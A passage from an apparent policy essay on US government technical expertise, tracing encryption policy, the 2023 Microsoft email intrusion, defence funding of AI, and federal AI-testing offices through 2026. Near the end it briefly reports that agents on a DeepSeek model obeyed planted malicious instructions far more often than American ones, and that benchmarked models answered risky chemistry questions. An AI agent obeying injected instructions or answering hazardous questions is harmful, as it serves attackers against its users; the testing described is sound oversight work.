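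Even so, government approval made DES a success. Federal agencies had to use it for unclassified data that needed encryption, and banks trusted it because the government had endorsed it. Smid and Branstad report that by 1988 one payment network was using DES to protect messages worth $1.5 trillion a week.

### Public-key encryption

Before two people could exchange secret messages with DES, they had to find a safe way to share a secret key. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman proposed a solution, public-key encryption, in which each person has two related keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the owner's private key can decrypt it. Diffie and Hellman did not have a complete system of this kind, but they showed how two strangers could agree on a secret key over an open line. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts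 Institute of Technology devised a practical system, RSA.

British government scientists had already made these discoveries in secret. The textbook extract *Non-secret encryption* recounts that James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, had the basic idea in 1969 but could not find a way to implement it. Cocks (1973) described a method in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* that was essentially RSA. The receiver multiplies two prime numbers and sends out the product, which anyone can use to encrypt a message. Reading the message requires the original primes, and nobody knows a fast way to recover them if they are large enough. GCHQ did not disclose the work until 1997, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. GCHQ's lead of several years did not let the British government control what American academics discovered for themselves.

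### The attempt to restrain publication

In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the engineers' professional society that its members' papers and talks on encryption might break export law, since foreigners could read or hear them. The Senate staff concluded that Meyer had acted on his own. Stanford's researchers consulted the university's lawyers and presented their work anyway. The NSA also imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin, but the order was later withdrawn.

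In 1980 the NSA offered to take over all of the National Science Foundation's funding of unclassified encryption research, which would have let it check every proposal for secrets. The White House decided that both agencies should fund the work. That year the NSA settled for a voluntary arrangement under which researchers could send it their papers before publication. The National Research Council found that the NSA had asked for only a few changes by 1996.

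The restricted-data rule gave the government much stronger powers over atomic research than it had over encryption. In 1979 a court temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that drew on public sources. Congress never passed a comparable law for encryption. The NSA's mathematicians could recognise an important paper immediately, but the agency had little legal power to stop its publication.

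### The Clipper chip

In the mid-1980s the NSA announced that it would stop endorsing DES products after 1988 and promote classified hardware that did not work with them. Banks faced the cost of replacing their equipment. Partly in response, Congress passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards (soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST), responsible for protecting unclassified federal data.

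The act gave NIST authority, but most of the government's experts still worked at the NSA. Under a 1989 agreement, the NSA provided NIST with technical help, and staff from both agencies met in a joint working group. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1994 that these private discussions could delay, change or end a proposed standard without the public notice and oversight that the law required. Officials at both agencies disputed this conclusion.

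Their most controversial joint project began after AT&T announced an encrypted telephone in 1992. The FBI feared that such phones would make wiretaps useless. On 16 April 1993 the White House proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls with a secret NSA method but let the police decrypt them. Each chip had its own permanent key, and the government would keep a copy in two halves, one at NIST and the other at the Treasury Department. During a call, the chip would also transmit the temporary key for that call, encrypted with the permanent one. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves, recover the temporary key and listen.

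Almost all the written comments NIST received opposed the Clipper plan, but NIST adopted the standard in February 1994. Civil liberties groups did not want the government to hold the keys. Computer companies expected foreign customers to reject a product that American officials could unlock, and cryptographers objected that they could not examine its secret encryption method. Members of Congress from both parties also opposed the plan. The government had a serious case, since police had long been able to tap phones with a court's permission. But Clipper was voluntary, so the criminals most worried about wiretaps could buy other encryption products.

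In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, reported that a user could keep Clipper's strong encryption while making the police's copy of the key useless. The NSA replied that anyone wanting to avoid a wiretap would probably choose an easier way. That was true, but in saying so the NSA conceded its critics' point that people could avoid wiretaps by not using Clipper, since it was voluntary.

Officials hoped government purchases would establish the technology in the market. AT&T put Clipper in its phone, and in 1995 the Defense Department ordered 750,000 cards using the same encryption method. Few private customers wanted the phones, however, and the government eventually gave up on Clipper. The case fits Buchanan's argument in that officials tried to control a technology and could not. But the government failed despite having some of the world's best cryptographers. It had no law against other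 forms of encryption, and many users distrusted the NSA because its other job was to read people's messages.

### Export controls, 1996–2000

The government had more power over exports. It treated strong encryption as a weapon of war, and the NSA advised the State and Commerce departments on which products could leave the country. Many companies did not want to make a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, so the export rules also affected what people could buy at home.

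The Clinton administration loosened the rules in several steps. It first offered companies better terms if they adopted "key recovery", which, like Clipper, let someone other than the user give the police the key.

| Period | What American companies could generally export |
|---|---|
| Before December 1996 | Keys of up to 40 bits; most stronger products needed a State Department licence |
| From December 1996 | Keys of 56 bits for two years, if the company promised to develop key recovery |
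| From December 1998 | Keys of 56 bits without key recovery, and stronger ones for banks and some other users |
| From January 2000 | Keys of any length in retail products after one government review, except to seven countries |

The controls failed partly because people can copy software at almost no cost. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years but brought no charges. In 1995 the MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, because the export rules treated printed material more leniently than software. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the controls on source code violated freedom of speech. The court agreed to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

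Foreign companies also had no reason to obey American limits. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. American companies complained that the rules were costing them sales without keeping strong encryption from anyone, and more than half of the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to relax them. Even the NSA supported looser controls by the late 1990s, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015).

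The chip controls that Buchanan helped design were easier to enforce than the encryption controls because advanced chips come from a few enormous factories, while anyone with a computer can copy an encryption program. Technical expertise could not make up for that difference, which also matters for the export controls the government placed on AI models in June 2026.

NIST later had more success by working in public. In 1997 it invited cryptographers everywhere to propose a replacement for DES and to attack one another's designs. It chose a Belgian design and adopted it in 2001 as the Advanced Encryption Standard, which is still in general use. A civilian agency could therefore choose a good standard without inventing it. But NIST still relied on the NSA for other work. In 2013 documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had put a back door in a random-number generator that NIST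 had approved. NIST withdrew the generator, and outside advisers said the agency must be able to evaluate the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

### The 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service

Companies now run many of the networks that the government uses. Microsoft stores email for several federal departments on its own computers. When a user logs in, Microsoft issues a digital pass and signs it with a secret key to show that it is genuine. In May 2023 hackers linked to China began forging these passes with a stolen key. They broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the American ambassador to China.

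The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how the State Department discovered the break-in. The department's security staff noticed unusual activity on 15 June. The next day an alert they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", found suspicious entries in a log of who had opened which mailboxes. Microsoft supplied this log only to customers who paid for a premium service. The alert had given false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft. The Commerce Department learned from Microsoft a week later that it was a victim.

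The State Department's staff could not have built Microsoft's email system, but they were informed buyers in that they knew what normal use looked like, much as the CIA's photo interpreters knew what they needed from the CORONA camera. They still depended on Microsoft to identify most of the other victims and cancel the stolen key. The hackers had already taken about 60,000 emails from the department.

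Microsoft did not fully understand what had happened either. It had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in 2021. A flaw in its software allowed the key to open government and business accounts as well. The company examined 46 possible explanations for the theft but had not found the answer when the board reported, partly because it lacked the necessary logs. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation, but soon realised that it had no evidence for an essential part. It did not correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

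The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts set up in 2022, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer keys in 2021 after the process caused an outage, and it had no automatic warning for keys that were too old. Other large providers had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. The board recommended that providers stop charging extra for basic security logs, a change Microsoft had recently begun to make. It also wanted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian agency for protecting networks, to check the largest providers' safeguards every year and publish the results.

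These were only recommendations, since the board had no power to fine Microsoft or order changes. But it brought government knowledge into a public inquiry through members such as Robert Joyce, a former NSA director of cybersecurity. Joyce wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that Microsoft had since made a significant effort to improve its security. Customers and rival experts could check the board's reasoning, unlike the NSA's reasoning on DES.

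### The end of the review board and the cuts at CISA

The Trump administration dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board's members in January 2025, along with everyone on the Department of Homeland Security's other advisory committees. The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. Critics had reasonable complaints about how the board chose its members and cases, but the administration could have changed those rules without stopping the investigation. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Push to Revive Cyber Safety Review Board* reports that a senior official promised to restore the board "at the right time". There was no public sign of its return by late 2026.

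CISA lost much of its own expertise during the same period. Its staff fell from about 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 by March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Loses Workers as DHS Shutdown Drags On, Acting Director Says*. A long government shutdown was adding to the losses, and the acting director told Congress that six technical specialists had resigned on a single day. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that those dismissed earlier included members of the "red teams" that test networks by attacking them. The administration said it was removing waste and returning CISA to its core work after what it considered censorship in the agency's efforts against misinformation.

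The administration's plans for CISA then became hard to reconcile. Its proposed 2027 budget would cut about $700 million and 900 jobs from the agency, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*. But in June 2026 the Homeland Security secretary said that CISA probably needed about 600 more people. An executive order that month also gave CISA and the NSA the new task of developing classified tests for AI models with advanced hacking abilities, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026).

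In November the White House replaced its national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A person familiar with the decision said he lacked the credentials for the job, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. On 25 November the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people in critical jobs, expected to hire over 400 more and was exempt from the usual hiring limits. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* notes that the agency still had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. Hiring 400 more would leave it several hundred short of that level, even if nobody else left. In September about 250 prospective employees were still waiting for security clearances, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*.

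## AI, 1956–2022: from defence grants to private laboratories

The American state never had a monopoly on AI expertise like the one the NSA once had on encryption expertise. The fourth step in Buchanan's argument, that the state did not build AI, fairly describes today's models. But the Defense Department paid for most American AI research from the 1960s to the 1990s, so whether the state "built" AI depends partly on how much that earlier work counts.

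### Defence money for university laboratories

AI began with private money. In the summer of 1956 the mathematician John McCarthy brought researchers together at Dartmouth College to work on machines that could simulate human intelligence. The Rockefeller Foundation contributed $7,500, and companies paid their own researchers to take part. IBM was an early supporter but soon lost interest. According to the National Research Council, an internal IBM report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI.

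The Air Force was already paying for some of the best work. The Logic Theorist, a program presented at Dartmouth, could prove theorems in mathematical logic. Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw had developed it through RAND, and the Air Force had covered nearly all the cost, including that of the computer.

In 1962, ARPA opened the computing office that later paid for the ARPANET. The office turned small AI projects at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University into large laboratories. Its first director, J. C. R. Licklider, justified AI research as a way to improve military command systems, but he and his successors let researchers choose most of their own problems. MIT's main computing project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

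Congress reduced this freedom in 1969 with the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to research of "direct and apparent" use to the military. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a very sceptical survey of AI for Britain's science research council, and a Pentagon panel raised some of the same doubts. ARPA then moved money out of robotics and into projects with a clearer military purpose.

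ARPA also had to learn how to judge the research it funded. In 1971 it began a five-year programme to build a computer that could understand continuous speech, at $3 million a year. Carnegie Mellon's system came closest to the target and may have exceeded it, but nobody had fully settled in advance how to test the results. Some managers thought the programme had failed, and the agency did not fund a planned second stage.

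When the agency returned to speech recognition in 1984, it first agreed on tests with researchers. It and the National Bureau of Standards then compared systems every year, including entries from AT&T and several foreign universities. Critics thought the common tests discouraged unusual approaches, but government staff could now compare systems they had not built, and successful methods spread quickly. The Commerce Department later put its AI Safety Institute in the same bureau, by then renamed NIST.

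### The Strategic Computing Initiative

In 1983 the agency, by then renamed DARPA, announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year programme to build intelligent machines. Congress was worried about a Japanese project with similar aims, and President Reagan was raising defence spending. DARPA had spent just over $1 billion on the initiative by the time it ended in June 1993, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002), a history that DARPA at first helped to fund.

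Better chips were supposed to make faster computers possible, and these would run better AI software. The software would control three military systems: an unmanned land vehicle for the Army, a computer assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. Robert Kahn, the co-designer of TCP/IP, conceived the programme and wanted to follow the research wherever it made progress. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, insisted on the military systems and a timetable for them because he thought he could not sell the plan otherwise. DARPA never settled this disagreement, and Roland counts at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme.

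Federal spending on AI research, including the Strategic Computing initiative, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. About 60 per cent of the initiative's money went to industry, and most of its main AI contractors were established defence companies.

The results were uneven. Work on speech recognition and language met or exceeded the goals set in 1983, and the Navy received two useful planning programs. But DARPA cancelled the land vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Computers could not yet interpret camera images reliably. Expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, worked only on the tasks their makers designed them for. Even so, Roland reports a claim that one program, which planned the movement of supplies in the 1991 Gulf War, justified everything the initiative had spent on AI.

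DARPA helped prove that computers with thousands of processors could work, although programmers found them hard to use. Thinking Machines, which made the best known of these machines, filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

DARPA kept little of what it had learned from Strategic Computing. By the late 1980s it had moved on to fast scientific computing, and the managers who began the initiative had left. Congress never asked for a full account of the results. When Roland and his colleague Philip Shiman researched the history, they found more and better documents in the garages, attics and basements of former employees than they got from the agency. Much of the technical knowledge survived in the universities and companies where the researchers worked.

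### Neural networks and chips

Today's models descend from neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units. These networks learn from examples by adjusting the strength of their connections. The Navy paid for an early one, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, in the late 1950s, and later helped fund a 1986 paper that made an effective training method widely known. According to Roland, a related approach influenced Strategic Computing, DARPA's largest AI programme, in the late 1980s but lost importance before the programme ended. The programme therefore seems to have put much less into neural networks than into expert systems.

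Other funders helped keep neural network research going. At AT&T's Bell Laboratories, Yann LeCun developed networks that banks used to read cheques. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which relies heavily on public money, supported a group led by Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. Canadian as well as American public money therefore contributed to the foundations of modern AI.

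Public money also helped develop the chips. The armed forces and NASA bought most of the first integrated circuits in the early 1960s, which helped manufacturers lower their costs. In the early 1980s DARPA set up MOSIS, a service that made small batches of chips for researchers. Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program* credits MOSIS with solving a cost problem that had held back chip research. DARPA had less success with the specialised AI computers it bought for researchers, because cheaper general-purpose machines soon overtook them.

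From 1988 the US government gave about $100 million a year to Sematech, a consortium of American chipmakers that matched the money and worked on manufacturing methods. In the early 2000s a DARPA grant helped Ian Buck, a Stanford student, adapt graphics processors for general calculations. Nvidia, which designed such processors for video games, then hired him to develop the idea.

### Why companies took the lead

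A university team could still lead the field in 2012. That year Hinton and two of his students entered a neural network in a contest to identify objects in photographs. They had trained it on two graphics processors made for video games. Its error rate was about 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. The photographs came from ImageNet, a public collection that academics had assembled partly with federal money.

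Google hired all three researchers in 2013 by paying $44 million for a company they had just founded. Pay rose quickly across the field. OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, paid its research director more than $1.9 million in 2016, about ten times the top salary in the government's Senior Executive Service. The Bell Report had criticised a pay gap in 1962, but Congress could not have closed one of this size by adjusting the federal pay scale.

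Companies also had more data, because they recorded what millions of people wrote, bought and searched for. This advantage was smaller for language models, which learn largely from public websites that a university could also copy. But few universities could afford the computers to process that much text.

Training a neural network requires an enormous number of simple calculations, and graphics processors can do many of them at once, so a company could train a larger network by buying more processors. In 2020 OpenAI researchers reported that a language model's errors fell predictably as they increased its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Executives could now estimate how much a larger model would improve before paying for it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year, had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), up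 from 1.5 billion in its 2019 predecessor.

OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise money for computing and staff. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) says the costs are too high for academic laboratories to meet alone, and that industry carried out almost all of the largest training runs.

### Industry's share of the field

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the shift in a 2023 article in *Science*, which MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* summarises. They found that companies increasingly dominated computing power, data and skilled researchers, and therefore research results too. The annual statistics in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* can be used to update some of their figures.

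| Measure | The 2023 study | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Industry's share of AI models | 11% of the largest models in 2010; 96% in 2021 | 91.6% of notable models in 2025 |
| Share of new North American AI PhDs who joined industry | 21% in 2004; almost 70% in 2020 | 62.75% in 2024 |
| Annual spending on AI | In 2021, more than $340 billion by industry worldwide and $1.5 billion by US civilian agencies | In 2024, more than $109 billion in private investment and $1.8 billion requested by the Defense Department for research and testing |

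In 2025 Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the later data, counted 87 "notable" models from industry and one from a university, so the figures for models do not show that industry has lost ground since 2021. Epoch AI chooses notable models for their technical advances, historical importance or citations, not only for their size.

The spending figures show a very large gap but not its exact size, because the $340 billion covers everything companies spent on AI, not only research, and the public figure for the same year leaves out defence. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) is the source for the Defense Department's request, and argues that the department is still a major investor in AI. Government spending is also hard to count because, according to SCSP (2024), a technology policy group, there is no standard, timely record of what Congress authorises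 and provides for AI research. DeepMind may offer a better comparison. Alphabet spent $1.5 billion on that laboratory alone in 2019, as much as all US civilian agencies allocated to AI two years later.

The share of new AI PhDs going into industry has fallen since its peak of 77 per cent in 2022, according to *AI in Academia* (Boston, 2026), which cites the new Stanford HAI index. An earlier edition of the index put the 2022 share at 70.7 per cent. The number of new AI PhDs grew by 22 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and the whole increase went to universities. Federal grants helped train many AI researchers, but Stanford HAI found that fewer than 5 per cent of new PhDs joined government in any year from 2010 to 2024.

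Ahmed and his co-authors wanted universities to keep enough capability to audit companies' models or build alternatives, rather than to produce a particular share of AI research. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being "priced out". Their access has also worsened in one respect, since developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Even a professor with a large research grant may be unable to check how a company made its model.

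### What the public money bought

The economist Mariana Mazzucato argued in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) that governments often take the greatest risks in innovation while companies collect most of the rewards. Her best-known example is the iPhone, whose touch screen, satellite navigation and internet connection drew on public research. Its voice assistant, Siri, grew out of a DARPA AI project. She concluded that the public should share in the profits from technology it helped pay for.

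The history of AI gives her argument considerable support. According to the National Research Council, the federal government paid for most of America's early digital computers and the vast majority of university computing research. Without that money, companies would have had fewer trained people to hire and fewer published ideas to use.

Kim argues, by contrast, that companies built the foundations of today's AI with their own capital. On this view, an old grant for speech recognition does not help an official understand a language model that a company trained last year.

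| Question | University AI laboratories, about 1970 | The largest language models, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | Mostly the Defense Department | Companies and their investors |
| Who owned the results? | The universities, though researchers published most of them | The companies |
| Who operated the systems? | Researchers and students | Company staff |
| Who understood them? | The researchers; ARPA's managers while they served | Company researchers, in part |
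| Who could command? | ARPA, by renewing or ending its support | Company executives; no American law dealt specifically with these models |

Mazzucato and Kim could accept nearly all of this table, but they differ over why the payments matter. Mazzucato uses them to decide who deserves the profits, whereas Buchanan and Kim want to know whether the state can understand and direct the technology. These questions are separate, since taxpayers may deserve a share of the profits from a system even if no official understands it.

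The main disagreement is about whether paying for research leaves the state with useful knowledge. DARPA's loss of records suggests that an agency can fund a technology for ten years and retain very little. But the grants also created university departments whose members do not work for AI companies, and officials can hire or consult them. Widder and colleagues report that the Defense Department still provides 42 per cent of Carnegie Mellon's research funding. Academics in these departments understand how neural networks learn, which would help a regulator question a company's claims, but they would need to test a particular model to know what it can do.

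Kim also argues that companies moved first in AI because they could see its commercial value early. She writes that the state went first with the internet while private investors waited. By the time governments began asking how to govern AI, a few companies already had the data, staff and computers they needed.

This explanation fits the years after 2012 well, but not the earlier history, in which IBM lost interest around 1960 and many of the expert-systems companies of the 1980s failed. Public money supported AI for decades before companies found a reliable way to profit from it. Early commercial value also does not always keep the state out. AT&T saw the value of communications satellites early, but Congress still put COMSAT in charge of the American part of the international system. Congress made no comparable attempt with AI.

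### The Defense Innovation Unit and Project Maven

By 2015 the Pentagon wanted to buy from technology companies that had little experience of government work. That year Defense Secretary Ash Carter opened a Silicon Valley office, later called the Defense Innovation Unit. The office described military problems and asked companies for products that might solve them. It used a type of contract that avoided many of the usual purchasing rules, so a start-up could get a contract in months instead of years.

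The best-known attempt to use commercial AI was Project Maven, which began in 2017. Drones and other aircraft were sending back more video than the military could examine, even with analysts watching screens for 12 hours at a time. In a 2021 ITIF interview, *AI and Defense Innovation, With Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan*, the general who ran Maven says his team searched the Defense Department for software it could use within six months to a year, but found good research and nothing ready. The Silicon Valley office and In-Q-Tel, a CIA-funded investment firm, pointed out that YouTube already handled enormous amounts of video, according to notes Steve Blank published on a talk by Shanahan.

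Within four months of official approval, Maven had contracts with four start-ups, and Google joined two months later. The first program reached troops in combat about six months after the project began. Shanahan admits it was crude. In Afghanistan, it could not classify women in full-length burqas because the training examples had not included any. The developers added video from the field and improved the software, in some cases about every two weeks.

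The companies could not have done this alone. The Pentagon had the video, some of it on tapes that staff collected in pickup trucks, and its analysts knew what they needed to find. Shanahan wanted the analysts to be demanding customers who reported every fault. The CIA's photo interpreters had helped improve CORONA's camera in much the same way. Because Maven's users could judge its results, the Pentagon was to some extent an informed buyer. But it did not have enough specialists to write the software itself, and Shanahan said it could never match the number of machine-learning PhDs at Google, Microsoft or Amazon.

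In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stop working on the Pentagon's Project Maven because they did not want it to help build technology for war. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract, which ended in 2019. Shanahan says that the engineers on the project were "world class" and were not among the protesters.

Google could afford to leave because it made most of its money from advertising. The Martin Company, which sold almost entirely to the military in 1958, would have found it much harder to refuse a defence contract. Blank notes that many twentieth-century companies had kept a separate division for government work, and that Silicon Valley had to relearn such lessons. A separate division might have kept employees who objected to military work away from it, but would also have made sharing staff and ideas harder.

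Maven continued with other suppliers. Shanahan had sought out start-ups, which needed the work and were willing to do it for the military. In 2018 the Defense Department set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, with Shanahan as its first director, to spread Maven's methods to the rest of the armed forces. By 2020 the center had about 200 people, including contractors. It concentrated on products the military could use soon. Shanahan said in 2021 that he left artificial general intelligence, AI with broad human-like abilities, to researchers looking 50 to 100 years ahead. Many experts agreed with him at the time, although OpenAI had already released GPT-3.

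The Pentagon could replace Google because many companies knew how to identify objects in video. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, only a few companies could train the largest language models. A refusal by one of them would leave the government with far fewer alternatives.

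## Government offices that examine AI models, 2022–2026

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, neither the American nor the British government had an office dedicated to testing large language models. By 2026 both had one, the European Union had one with legal powers, and China was reviewing chatbots before their public release. None of these bodies trains frontier models. If Buchanan's second premise, that a state comes to understand a technology by building it, is right, they should have struggled to learn much.

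### The American reporting rule

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies training or planning to train very large AI models to report to the Commerce Department on the training, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report too. The order relied on a part of the Defense Production Act that lets the government demand information about industries that matter to national defence.

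The order used computing thresholds to decide which companies it covered. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, gives the main ones as 10²⁶ calculations for training a model and a capacity of 10²⁰ for a data centre, which the order measured in calculations per second. A data centre of that capacity running at full speed would reach the model threshold in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4, the best-known model of the time, had taken about a fifth of the calculations needed to reach the model threshold, so the rule mainly covered models that did not yet exist.

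An official needs little technical knowledge to apply such a threshold. Few companies could afford enough chips for training on this scale, and larger training runs had reliably produced more capable models, so the amount of calculation used in training was a fair guide to which models deserved attention. Caputo warned in 2025 that this measure was becoming less reliable. Newer "reasoning" models improve partly by doing more calculation when they answer a question, and the threshold measured only the calculation done in training, so a company could release a more capable model without crossing it.

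The Commerce Department began demanding reports from AI developers in early 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reports on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reports were confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how much officials learned. But the government had found a legal way to get information about private AI projects without building anything itself, and it gave this up by political choice.

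The 2023 order also told agencies to recruit AI specialists. By October 2024 the White House had counted about 250 hires, far fewer than the thousand or more that Buchanan remembers. His figure probably covers a wider range of jobs, since he told ChinaTalk that the hires were spread across many agencies. Many of the recruits went to help agencies use AI, which is different work from testing a company's model. Buchanan also worried about losing people who already had both kinds of knowledge, such as Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's chief AI officer, whom the Trump administration dismissed.

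### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute within days of the order and put it in NIST, the standards agency that had run speech-recognition tests for DARPA in the 1980s. The institute hired Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions, as head of AI safety. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. That autumn the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested one model from each company. This was pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before its general release. The institute could recommend changes, but the companies decided whether to make them.

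In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, he presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", but the centre went on testing models for much the same dangers. The U.S. Department of Commerce also gave it the new duties of looking for back doors in adversaries' AI systems and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. CAISI now had to examine American models and also defend the companies that made them, a mild version of the AEC's dual mandate.

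CAISI could publish most freely about Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that software agents based on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than agents based on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted for them to find. NIST also lists an April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI needed nobody's permission to test them. The finding that a Chinese rival was less secure was also welcome in Washington, though this is not evidence that the finding was wrong.

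CAISI depended on the companies for access to the leading American models. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Companies often supplied versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, so that testers could see what a model was able to do, including tasks it would normally refuse. Specialists from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing on classified systems, where officials can use secret knowledge of weapons or hacking that no company has.

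### CAISI in 2026

In April the Commerce Department appointed Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as the centre's director. He moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job. The White House removed him four days later. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Washington Post*, says officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. The government needed someone with experience at a leading AI company, but anyone with that experience was likely to have ties that some people in politics disliked.

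His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering, then became acting head as well. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments in June, a month after the Commerce Department removed details of the new testing agreements from its website without explanation. On 3 August the White House said it had completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

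In the autumn the administration renamed the office again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September, describes six teams, including ones for hacking and for chemical and biological risks, and says that none is hiring. It also mentions 17 tasks that the president's AI plan gave the centre.

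Some research still appeared, including a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the centre and published in October. The questions cover knowledge that could be used for good or harm, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models often answered even when they had identified a question as risky. But the results, which Scale published, compare about 30 models on one test and do not replace the government's own assessments of particular models.

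The centre's place in government also became unclear. According to NIST's page, the centre reports to NIST's director. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre's officials were reporting informally to a White House office. It relied on two anonymous former officials. The White House did not answer specific questions about this. It replaced Cairncross the same month.

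The case for moving the testers closer to the White House is reasonable. A White House official told The Information, the source of the October report, that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the move was needed. Transformer found that CAISI was only marginally involved when the administration put export controls on Anthropic's most capable models in June, even though the centre seems to have tested one of those models a few days before. Testers who work near the president may be able to get their results to the people who make such decisions.

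They may also find it harder to report unwelcome findings. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften or withhold results to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, objected that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside other concerns, such as consumer protection. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a result. But outsiders have had few results to check since June, and no law specific to the centre protects its director or requires it to publish.

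The centre is also short of money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts its funding at $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the previous two years. Transformer reports that a loan from a government technology fund brings this year's total to about $15 million. The $10 million would have paid for five people at the salary OpenAI gave its research director in 2016. Kratsios told Congress that the centre could use more money, and that experts in testing could easily earn more elsewhere. He hoped to recruit them for "tours of duty", much as ARPA recruited its managers in the 1960s. Bills in Congress would increase the centre's budget and establish it in law.

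Transformer nevertheless reports that CAISI is widely believed to have some of the best technical staff in Washington. However, no company or agency has to act on what they find. CAISI seems to have a fair amount of the expertise that Buchanan thinks the state lacks, but very little of the authority, money and independence that regulatory capacity also requires.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

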